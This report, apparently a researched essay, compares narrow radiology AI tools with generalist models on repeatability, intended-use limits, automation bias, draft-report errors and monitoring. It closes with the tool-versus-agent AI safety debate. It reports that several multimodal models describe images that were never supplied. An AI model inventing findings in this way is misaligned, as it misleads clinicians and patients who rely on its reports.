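Gemini 3 Pro's average of 57% on these cases came from three runs that scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50. Datta and colleagues call this performance stable. The total is fairly stable, with a range of 8 percentage points, but a doctor also needs to know whether the model would give the same patient the same diagnosis each time. Two runs that each get 30 of 50 cases right could have as few as 10 correct cases in common. Checking this would require a case-by-case comparison of the three runs, which the team's post doesn't include.

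### New prompts and new versions

Small changes in wording can also affect the answer. Asadi and colleagues repeated their test of missing images after telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence. This instruction, which a doctor might add to discourage invention, increased it in all but one of the models, and most of them then described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. The models' public chat websites detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage.

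A hospital can keep its prompt fixed, but the company that runs the model may replace it. On the 50 cases of *Radiology's Last Exam*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% in November. Despite the improvement, a radiologist who had spent those months learning where the older version failed would have had to start again. Asadi and colleagues found that some newer versions were worse than their predecessors in one respect, describing missing images more often.

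None of these studies measured the effect of an unannounced update, although Buckley and colleagues warn that updates to commercial models could make their results impossible to reproduce. Hospitals have some protection if the company offers dated versions, such as the version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Asadi and colleagues used. A hospital can also keep its own copy of an open-weight model.

The makers of narrow tools also update their products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration expects updates to an authorised AI device to follow a change plan it has reviewed in advance, according to *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*. The paper warns that even improvised changes to a prompt could cause regulatory trouble. A doctor who uses a public chatbot to read a scan has no reviewed change plan to rely on.

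Between updates, a narrow tool normally gives the same output every time it analyzes the same image, even when that output is wrong. An adapted foundation model that ends in a classifier does too, so repeatability depends more on the form of the output than on how general the model is. A narrow tool can still give a different result for a new image of the same patient, as the upgrade to the mammography machines showed. But a repeatable mistake is easier to investigate, because a hospital can send the image to the maker, who will see the same error and can check whether a new version corrects it. If a model's answers vary, the maker may run the same image and find nothing wrong.

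Repeatability also makes software updates easier to notice. A hospital could run the same set of old images through its software every week. With a narrow tool, any change in a score would mean that someone had altered the software or the computer it runs on. Gemini 3 Pro's total score on 50 cases varied by up to four points between runs with the same settings, so a three-point drop could be due to an update or chance.

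## Findings and images outside a model's stated use

Some of a model's failures are predictable from its maker's stated use, before anyone tests it. A device's intended use is the task, patients and users for which a regulator has allowed a company to sell it. The FDA's *BoneView 1.1-US 510(k) Summary*, for example, describes a narrow tool from the French company Gleamer, intended to identify and highlight fractures on radiographs while a doctor reads them. If one of those radiographs shows a bone tumour, the doctor can expect this version not to report it.

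That knowledge helps only if the doctor remembers the limits, which vary between versions and countries. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* describes a later version of BoneView with the CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. This version checks for dislocations, bone lesions and joint effusions (fluid in a joint) as well as fractures, in patients aged two and over. A doctor who moved from a hospital with this version to one with the US version could mistake the lack of a warning for evidence that a joint isn't dislocated.

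### Paget's disease read as normal

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, tested a tool with such limits on an exam designed for radiologists. In one part of the British qualifying exam, candidates have 35 minutes to read 30 radiographs and must get at least 27 right. The team gave ten mock versions to 26 radiologists who had recently passed the real exam, and to Smarturgences, a commercial tool from the French company Milvue. About half the radiographs were normal, and each of the others showed one abnormality.

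Milvue had trained the tool on more than 600,000 radiographs to detect seven findings: fractures, dislocations, fluid in a joint, fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas in the lungs, lung nodules and pneumothorax. This list is longer than a fracture detector's, but just as fixed. One exam image showed a pelvis in which Paget's disease had enlarged the bone and made it unusually dense. Of the 26 radiologists, 25 recognised the disease, but the tool classified the image as normal because Milvue had not trained it to detect Paget's.

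Anyone who knew the list could have predicted this error, but not most of the others. More than 90% of the radiologists correctly read 148 of the 300 radiographs, and the tool got 14 of these wrong. One of the 14 was the Paget's disease case, and the other 13 involved findings that the tool was supposed to handle. Ten of those were false alarms, such as fractures and lung opacities that weren't there, and three were missed fractures.

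### Weak spots within the stated use

*Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures* (Luiken, Lemke and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools on 2,926 radiographs from 1,037 adults at a Munich hospital. About 30% of the patients had a fracture.

| | BoneView | Rayvolve | RBfracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all fractures | 75.6% | 79.5% | 60.9% |
| Specificity, all fractures | 92.3% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
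| AUC, all fractures | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| AUC, joint effusions | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| AUC, dislocations | 0.54 | 0.62 | not given |

The tools did best on acute fractures, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88 and accuracies of no more than 91%. Only 13.7% of the patients had an acute fracture, so software that never reported one would still have been 86% accurate.

For multiple fractures, the AUCs were only 0.64 to 0.73. A hospital can act on this weakness more easily than on missed polyps or lung nodules, because a doctor can keep looking for other fractures after the tool marks one.

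The results for dislocations are more worrying because the European version of BoneView is meant to detect them, yet its AUC of 0.54 in Munich is barely better than chance. A doctor who has read the intended use knows not to rely on the tool for Paget's disease, but could reasonably rely on it for a dislocated shoulder. The intended use indicates which findings a tool should report, but a hospital needs test results for each one to know how often the tool will miss it.

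A tool's positive results can also be much more reliable than its negative ones. In *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs*, BoneView detected only 42% of knee effusions but gave no false positives in 54 knees without one. RBfracture detected 75% and gave five false positives. A doctor could trust BoneView when it reported fluid, but could not rule out an effusion when it reported none.

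A tool intended to detect fractures can miss almost all fractures of a particular type. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* found that three commercial tools each caught at least 92% of forearm fractures in children. *Artificial intelligence-based detection of paediatric appendicular skeletal fractures* found a similar overall sensitivity for BoneView (93%), but the tool detected only one of 18 bowing fractures, in which a child's bone bends without an obvious break. Nobody could have learned of this weakness from the tool's intended use, but a hospital that has read the study can warn its staff.

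Staff also need to interpret such results correctly. High specificity means few false alarms, so it is more useful for confirming a fracture than for ruling one out. Yet Morton reports in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* that the Munich team suggested RBfracture's high specificity makes it valuable for ruling out fractures. A tool used that way has to miss very few fractures, and RBfracture missed 39%. At the Munich hospital's fracture rate, about 15% of the patients RBfracture cleared would have had a fracture, compared with 9% for Rayvolve.

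### Checking whether an image suits the tool

A tool can reject some unsuitable images before it analyses them. Hospitals usually store scans as DICOM files, which contain both the image and information about it. Software can read the type of scan, the body part and the patient's age from the file and compare them with the intended use. This simple check fails if staff have entered the wrong body part or left the field blank.

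Developers can also check the image. They might train a small classifier to recognise body parts, and run the main model only if the classifier identifies, say, a hand or foot with high confidence. Or they can compare the embedding of a new image with those of the training images and reject it if it is too far from all of them. This could catch a photograph of a cat even if the developers had not anticipated one. But a strict distance limit would also reject some suitable images, and Kutlusan and Li's experiments suggest that distance from the training data is a poor predictor of whether a model will do badly.

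The mock exams provide a small test of such a check. Smarturgences is not certified for images of the skull, spine, teeth or abdomen, and 42 of the 300 radiographs fell outside its limits. It analysed all 258 suitable images and rejected 41 of the 42 unsuitable ones. The other was a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen, on which it reported a pneumothorax. One failure in 42 is about 2%, but with so few images the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to 13%.

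The tool did mark the false pneumothorax as uncertain, which gave doctors a second chance to notice that something was wrong. Across the exams, its positive results were right 51% of the time when it marked them as uncertain and 88% when it marked them as certain.

The handling of rejected images greatly affects a tool's apparent accuracy. Shelmerdine and colleagues scored the exams in four ways.

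| Treatment of the 41 rejected radiographs | Accuracy | Exams passed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 79.5% | 2 |
| Count the answer as "normal" | 77.3% | 1 |
| Count the answer as "abnormal" | 73.7% | 1 |
| Count the answer as wrong | 68.7% | 0 |

The paper reports no passes for the third method, but by its own counts the tool scored 29 out of 30 in one exam. The average radiologist scored about 85% and passed four exams.

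The first figure, 79.5%, is the relevant one for a hospital that uses the tool only on suitable images. The last is more relevant to whether the tool could replace a radiologist. Answering "normal" for every rejected image scores almost nine percentage points more than leaving them blank, because 26 of the 41 were normal. But in a hospital, the same policy would clear 15 patients with abnormal images, so software needs to distinguish "not analysed" from "nothing found".

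Researchers sometimes screen out unsuitable images themselves. *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* tested BoneView on 367 images from 16 children. The researchers left out images such as skulls and abdomens because the software, which Gleamer had trained on limbs, could not recognise them. They also expected it to do badly on the remaining images because its training data included few children under two. Knowing what a model was trained on can give researchers reason to expect poor results even when the images look suitable.

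Checking the input would not have caught the Paget's disease, because a pelvic X-ray is a suitable image for the tool. The software would have had to detect that the bone was abnormal without having learned the disease. A generalist model might flag such an abnormality, although the bowel injury study shows that a model sensitive to anything unusual can raise many false alarms. A tool's stated limits can also change with an update. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* (2022) reports that Milvue hoped a later version would read spine images. Users would then have to learn a new set of exclusions.

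### Giving a generalist model a boundary

A developer can restrict an adapted foundation model to a fixed set of findings as firmly as a narrow tool is restricted. The foundation model may encode many kinds of information about an image, but the final stage can report only the findings the developer has included. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which received US clearance in September 2026, seems to work this way. Imaging Technology News lists four categories of finding that it detects and localises: nodules, consolidation (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung), abnormalities of the pleural space around the lungs, and abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila (the central part of the chest and the roots of the lungs).

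These are the same four categories as in an earlier product, ChestView US. The FDA (2025) cleared that software after finding it "substantially equivalent", for its stated uses, to devices already on the market. This is the standard for 510(k) clearance, which Chest XRay also received. According to Sectra's *Chest Xray*, a product listing from before the September clearance, DeepHealth distributed ChestView US under the name Chest XRay.

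The earlier device, ChestView US, is for patients with symptoms or suspected abnormalities, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records. It aids radiologists and emergency doctors as they read the X-ray by drawing boxes, each with one of the four labels. The foundation model in the new version has therefore not widened the list of findings. If a patient's only abnormality is a broken rib, a doctor can expect no box, as with Paget's disease in Smarturgences.

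A foundation model can also support a much narrower product. Aidoc says in an announcement carried by the ICE Community that the FDA has cleared its rib fracture software, which runs on a foundation model called CARE1. The software does only triage, flagging suspected cases so that a radiologist can read them sooner.

A short list of findings doesn't make errors within each category predictable. "Pleural space abnormality" includes both fluid and pneumothorax, so good results for fluid could hide poor results for pneumothorax. A single fault in the model could also affect all four categories. Imaging Technology News reports that a product already used in Europe has the same underlying model and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. A fault in that model could therefore affect patients on both continents.

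A model's stated use may also expand. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, quotes a DeepHealth executive describing the product as a platform for "additional intelligent interactive experiences". Each new finding or feature would need its own test, even if adding it took little extra training.

### Breakthrough designations for report drafting

Companies also want to sell software that drafts whole reports. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough device designation to Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. In November it gave the same designation to Harrison.ai's software, which drafts reports using the company's radiology foundation models. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* describes a similar product with that designation.

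A designation gives a device priority in the FDA's review and its maker more opportunities for feedback, according to Healthcare Dive's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026), but it is not a clearance to market the device. To qualify, a device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or debilitating condition. Both companies say in their announcements that their software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

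*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that 16% of devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation have ever received marketing authorisation. Some of the other 84% are still in development, so that figure is not a failure rate. Harrison.ai has clearance for two of its four designated products.

The designation for First Read also covers far fewer findings than the product is meant to report. Aidoc (2026) states that the FDA granted it for four life-threatening findings. The company told Healthcare Dive that it expects the software to report on more than 100 pre-specified findings, but declined to provide the full list because the product isn't on the market yet. A fixed list of 100 findings would still set a limit, but only if Aidoc published it and the software could not report anything else.

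The FDA has not yet said how it will regulate generative AI, which produces text or images. Healthcare Dive reported in June 2026 that the agency had held two advisory panels on the subject. The agency had also issued draft guidance in early 2025 on transparency, bias and monitoring AI after release, but had not finalised it.

### Testing a report finding by finding

The maker of a tool with a few outputs can test each one. The clearance record for qXR-Detect, another chest X-ray tool, lists AUCs of 0.88 to 0.96 across its categories of finding, according to Innolitics. A hospital can compare those figures with its own needs and ignore the tool's output in any category where it performs badly.

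This becomes much harder as the list grows. Suppose a maker expects a sensitivity of 90% for one finding and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of patients with that finding is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If each patient had only one finding, testing four findings would require about 550 positive cases, and testing 100 would require about 13,800. Cases of rare findings would be the hardest to collect. For a disease that appears on one X-ray in 2,000, a maker would have to search about 276,000 routine X-rays to find 138 examples. The maker could instead gather known cases from specialist hospitals, but those cases might be more obvious than the ones seen at a general hospital.

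Testing each finding separately would still miss some errors, because results for one finding can depend on whether another is present, as they did in the bowel injury study. A list of 100 findings contains 4,950 pairs, which is too many to test them all, but a maker could test the most common or most dangerous ones.

A report may describe more than whether a disease is present, including which lung is affected, how severe the problem is and whether it has grown since the last scan. Harrison.ai's software uses earlier images and reports and the patient's history as well as the current image, so a test would also have to cover cases where some of that information is missing or wrong.

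Omissions from a draft report are ambiguous too. If the report doesn't mention the ribs, the software may have found them normal or may not be able to assess them, whereas a tool with four labels that draws no boxes has found none of its four categories. An explicit statement in the report, such as "no rib fracture", removes this ambiguity but also gives the maker another claim to test.

Harrison.ai has published results from testing its software on 14 findings that radiologists need to communicate promptly. On average, the software's draft reports contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without the software had missed. This suggests that the software could help, but the average might hide a finding that the drafts almost never included. The figure also excludes abnormalities that the radiologist saw and the draft missed, and it doesn't count false findings.

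Report drafting is easier to test when the software covers only one organ. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software* is about a cleared product that finds and describes breast lesions and helps with the report. According to HIT Consultant, it analyses features such as a lesion's shape and margins using BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images, and puts measurements into a draft for a doctor to review. A maker can check a measurement or margin description against an expert's, which is much harder to do with free text about an entire chest.

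### Patients who upload scans to chatbots

Patients can ask a general-purpose chatbot about a scan without involving a doctor, whereas BoneView is available in the United States only by prescription. Whether software counts as a medical device there depends largely on the use its maker intends, and a company that offers a chatbot for general questions doesn't have to define which scans or diseases the chatbot can handle. A warning that the chatbot can't replace a doctor applies equally to every scan, so patients can't learn from it which findings the model is likely to miss.

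Benchmark scores don't supply that boundary either. For example, a patient can't tell from a chatbot's total score on *Radiology's Last Exam* whether the chatbot would find a bowing fracture in a child's forearm. It may never have been tested on that task.

Input checks are also harder to apply. A patient may upload a screenshot or a phone photo of a screen, which lacks the information in the original DICOM file, so the model has to infer the body part and type of scan from the picture. Some models can reject an obviously unsuitable image, as Gemma 4 usually did when shown a cat, but they may still accept a real scan of a kind they read badly.

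The missing images may matter even more. A CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, and a patient might upload only one. If that slice doesn't include the tumour, even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong, and the patient could conclude that the whole scan was normal.

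## Whether clinicians can foresee and catch the errors

Knowing a model's weakness protects patients only if the person reading the scan remembers it while doing so. One obstacle is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as users' tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. A radiologist who knew which cases a model gets right and which it gets wrong could avoid both mistakes.

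### Learning where a model fails

To learn that boundary, a radiologist has to see enough of the model's errors, find out that they were errors, and work with a model whose behaviour stays the same. A game can easily provide all three conditions, as Bansal and colleagues' game did, but a hospital often can't.

Suppose one chest X-ray in 50 shows a nodule and a model misses one nodule in five. The model then misses a nodule about once in every 250 X-rays. A radiologist might need to see ten misses to notice that most of the missed nodules were behind the heart, which would mean reading about 2,500 X-rays.

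The radiologist would also have to recognise the model's misses. Radiologists learn nothing from a nodule that both they and the model overlook, so they learn mostly about the errors they could catch anyway.

Updates can make clinicians' knowledge of a tool's errors out of date. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a system working well might overlook a change in its performance after an update. Users of a generalist model that reports on many findings also have more to learn, because knowing how it fails on nodules may not help them predict how it fails on fractures.

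### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how radiologists respond when AI advice is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

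| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion correct | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These drops probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the team didn't measure how the radiologists performed without AI. The system was also simulated, and it was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. But the ten correct suggestions at the start reproduce a real problem, because people using a model that is usually right have little reason to expect its next error.

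A more recent experiment used a commercial narrow tool and did measure how readers performed without it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined the test mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026.

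On the 14 mammograms in which the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47). The readers always used the tool in their second reading, but practice should have made them better, so the order can't easily explain the fall in sensitivity.

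The tool's false alarms did less harm. On 14 cancer-free mammograms where the tool had marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool scored each mark out of 100, and low scores may have reassured them. For one normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, but two did with it.

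Hall notes that these readers had little experience using AI. With more practice, they might have learned when to distrust the tool, or they might have come to trust it more.

Less experienced readers seem more vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but the software doesn't mark the cancers it misses.

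People can also read images faster when software finds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, but made no difference when it found something. Readers therefore saved time only on the X-rays where any disease the AI had missed would be.

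The total harm can still be small if the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used an adapted foundation model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. This doesn't show that the pathologists rejected the model's error in the other 108 readings, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without help.

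### Time saved by editing drafts

When a generalist model drafts a report, the radiologist has to check the whole text as well as the image. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this in routine care. A group of 12 US hospitals trained a medical vision-language model on its own data and used it to draft reports on X-rays of any part of the body. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per report with a draft and 189 seconds without one, or 15.5% less time.

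Other studies have found both larger and smaller savings. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a study of 52,230 CT scans, also presented by Huang, in which generative AI raised reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists could accept, change or reject suggested pieces of text. Their writing time fell by 8%, which was not statistically significant. Those who accepted more suggestions saved more time.

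Saving time is harmful if radiologists do it by looking less carefully at the image rather than by typing less, and these totals don't separate the two. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists approved more drafts without changes as time went on. They may have learned that the drafts were reliable or started checking them less closely.

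### Errors kept and errors caught

Reports written from AI drafts have, on average, been at least as good as those written without them. Huang and colleagues found no difference in clinical accuracy when radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited drafts from a medical vision-language model averaged 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports.

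Aidoc has reported the largest improvement, with its drafting software, First Read. In a preliminary review of more than 20,000 cases, 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read had a discrepancy likely to matter clinically, compared with 4.4% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% with First Read and 4.8% without it.

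Drafts can introduce new errors even when they lower the overall error rate. If they prevented errors in 3% of CT reports and introduced them in 1%, the rate would fall from 4.4% to 2.4%, but some patients would be harmed by mistakes that their radiologist would not have made alone.

To measure this, researchers need to know which errors were in the drafts. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues came closest in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write simulated drafts for 20 chest CT scans, based on the original radiologists' reports, and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Three readers then wrote reports with and without the drafts. The median time was 435 seconds with a draft and 573 without. Reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

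Those averages imply about eight significant errors in the 30 reports that started as drafts. Roughly 15 of the drafts should have had at least one planted error, so the readers probably corrected many of the planted errors, although some may have been too minor to count as significant. The paper doesn't report how many planted errors remained. Four of its seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them had co-founded.

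Huang and colleagues didn't count surviving errors either, but their radiologists did edit the drafts. The changes amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays, though some may have been only stylistic. The drafts also contained findings that doctors had missed. An emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax after a doctor overlooked it, and called the patient back six hours later. The hospitals were testing a system that searched the drafts for pneumothorax, and it had identified the case, but it wasn't yet sending alerts.

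### No test with the same readers

None of these studies gave the same readers both a narrow tool and a generalist model. The experiments with narrow tools or simulated advice mostly measured how people respond to wrong advice, while the studies of drafts mostly measured the quality of all reports, including those with good drafts. So a 32-point fall in the first kind of study is compatible with a 2-point improvement in the second, and the difference doesn't show that drafts are safer.

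People will probably sometimes follow wrong advice from either kind of model. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. It is not known how much stronger or weaker the effect is for a drafted report. Researchers could measure this by giving the same readers the same scans with the same planted errors, once as marks on the image and once as sentences in a report.

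### Do reasons help a reader to check?

Fluent, well-reasoned reports may make errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. An experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, provides some evidence. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from general-purpose models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%.

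Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised their odds of accepting wrong ones by 71%. A reader who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would then accept 63%. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

The opposing argument is that reasons and locations give the reader something to check. This works well when the model reports a finding that isn't there, such as a nodule in the upper left lung, because a radiologist can look for it. Locations can also direct attention usefully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. But looking less at the rest of the breast can lead radiologists to miss a cancer there,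 as happened in the British experiment.

A model's reasons are less useful for catching errors when it describes the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. In one of Song and colleagues' cases, the model described a well-defined mass in the chest wall but suggested the wrong type of tumour, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Checking that the mass was there would not have exposed the mistake. In an experiment with deliberately biased AI, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

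Reasons and locations don't help clinicians notice what the model has left out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes outside imaging, notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. In Acosta and colleagues' experiment, the software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which would make an invented finding easy to notice but not a missing one. A narrow tool that marks nothing also gives no sign of missed disease, so catching it may depend less on the form of the output than on whether the radiologist examines the whole image first.

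### Monitoring a model in use

Hospitals can also look for errors after the reports are signed. They can count a narrow tool's alarms each week, but they first have to convert free text into data. Hall (2026) interviews Nina Kottler, an executive at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Kottler's team is working out how to use language models to extract findings from radiologists' reports and compare them with the AI's output. She says this shows how often the two agree but not which is right, so radiologists also review a sample of the cases.

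Some parts of a report are much easier to monitor than others.

| Part of the report | Possible automatic check | Errors that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, units, contradictions | Compare statements within the text | A wrong side repeated throughout |
| Named findings, such as pneumothorax | Compare the draft with the signed report | Errors the radiologist accepted |
| How often each finding appears | Compare with earlier months | Misses and false alarms that cancel out |
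| Disease left out of both versions | Compare with later scans or biopsies | Cases with no follow-up |

Language models can do the first check quickly. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Grok3 took about 12 seconds per report, while the fastest radiologist took 109. But errors are uncommon, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If 4% of 1,000 reports contain a text error, and a model catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it will raise 32 correct alarms and 48 false ones. A model that sees only the text also can't tell when a well-written report describes a nodule that doesn't exist.

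The second check has a less obvious flaw, because the signed report isn't independent of the draft. Suppose drafts miss 40 nodules in a month and radiologists add 15 of them. The comparison shows 15 disagreements, and the other 25 misses count as agreement. Stronger automation bias therefore makes the model look more accurate. The same distortion affects a narrow tool's results if radiologists see its marks before writing their reports.

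Corrections to signed reports are too rare to show whether clinicians catch the errors in a model's drafts. Huang and colleagues counted 16 corrections among 11,980 reports written before the model was introduced and 17 among the same number written with its drafts. Even an increase from 16 to 24 could have been due to chance.

Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images. These tests would reveal a change in the model but not in how radiologists use it. To detect the second kind of change, a hospital could have someone reread a random sample of scans without seeing the draft. If the model and the radiologist together miss a nodule on one X-ray in 500, rereading 500 X-rays a month would uncover about one such error a month, so collecting the ten that might reveal a pattern would take most of a year.

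## Do generalist models lose the safety claimed for tool-like AI?

Some writers on AI safety consider tool-like AI comparatively safe, mainly because a person makes the decisions and can reject the tool's advice. Radiologists have this freedom when they use imaging software, though they sometimes accept wrong advice. This view of tool-like AI is older than today's generalist imaging models, and its proponents disagree about whether a tool has to be narrow.

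### Where the idea comes from

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both use the available data to calculate which action would best achieve an aim. A tool then shows the user the result, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

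Karnofsky's definition of a tool includes general-purpose systems. He proposed a "tool-AGI", using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He accepted that such a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. By his definition, a model that reads every kind of scan is as much a tool as a fracture detector, as long as it only displays its findings.

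In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a large set of services with bounded tasks, rather than as a single agent with goals. A system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. For example, more knowledge of history or chemistry makes translation software better, but its task is still only to translate. Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. Developers can test a stable, purpose-built product at length before they release it.

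The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents. Users want results rather than advice, so companies have a reason to remove the person who approves each action. Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and what to compute.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He considers systems with high levels of all three the most dangerous, and would make their developers liable for harm even without proof of fault. A system that lacked one of the three could qualify for ordinary liability. For example, a capable general model that only provides information might qualify because it can't act on its own.

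Unlike Karnofsky, Aguirre also treats narrowness as a source of predictability. People can't foresee every move of a strong chess program, but they know it will only play chess. He argues that they may be unable to foresee even what kinds of things a general-purpose AI will do.

### An argument against generalist models

Parts of these accounts combine into an argument that hospitals lose something when they move to generalist models:

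1. Developers can write down a narrow tool's task and test the tool on it before anyone uses it.
2. The tool's errors are therefore few in kind and local, meaning that a fault in one tool does not affect other tasks.
3. A person decides what to do with the output.
4. Generalist models lack these features.

If all of this is true, a hospital that replaces its narrow tools with generalist models gives up the safety of tool-like AI.

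### Testing a task before use

The maker of a fracture detector can state its task in a sentence and test it with labelled radiographs. Aguirre wants more than a good test score from systems that act autonomously. He asks for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers provide for other safety-critical equipment.

Testing can supply such a number, but proving that failures are rare takes many cases. If a tool misses a share *p* of fractures, the chance that it catches all *n* fractures in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

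*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A tool would have to catch about 3,000 fractures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Real tools miss far more than that. The most sensitive of the three tools in the Munich comparison missed about a fifth of the fractures.

The number also applies only to images like those in the test. Most narrow algorithms lose accuracy on external tests, and the commercial tool tested on past British mammograms would have recalled far too many women at its original threshold. Stating the task precisely did not prevent this, because "find breast cancer on mammograms" doesn't specify which mammography machine is used.

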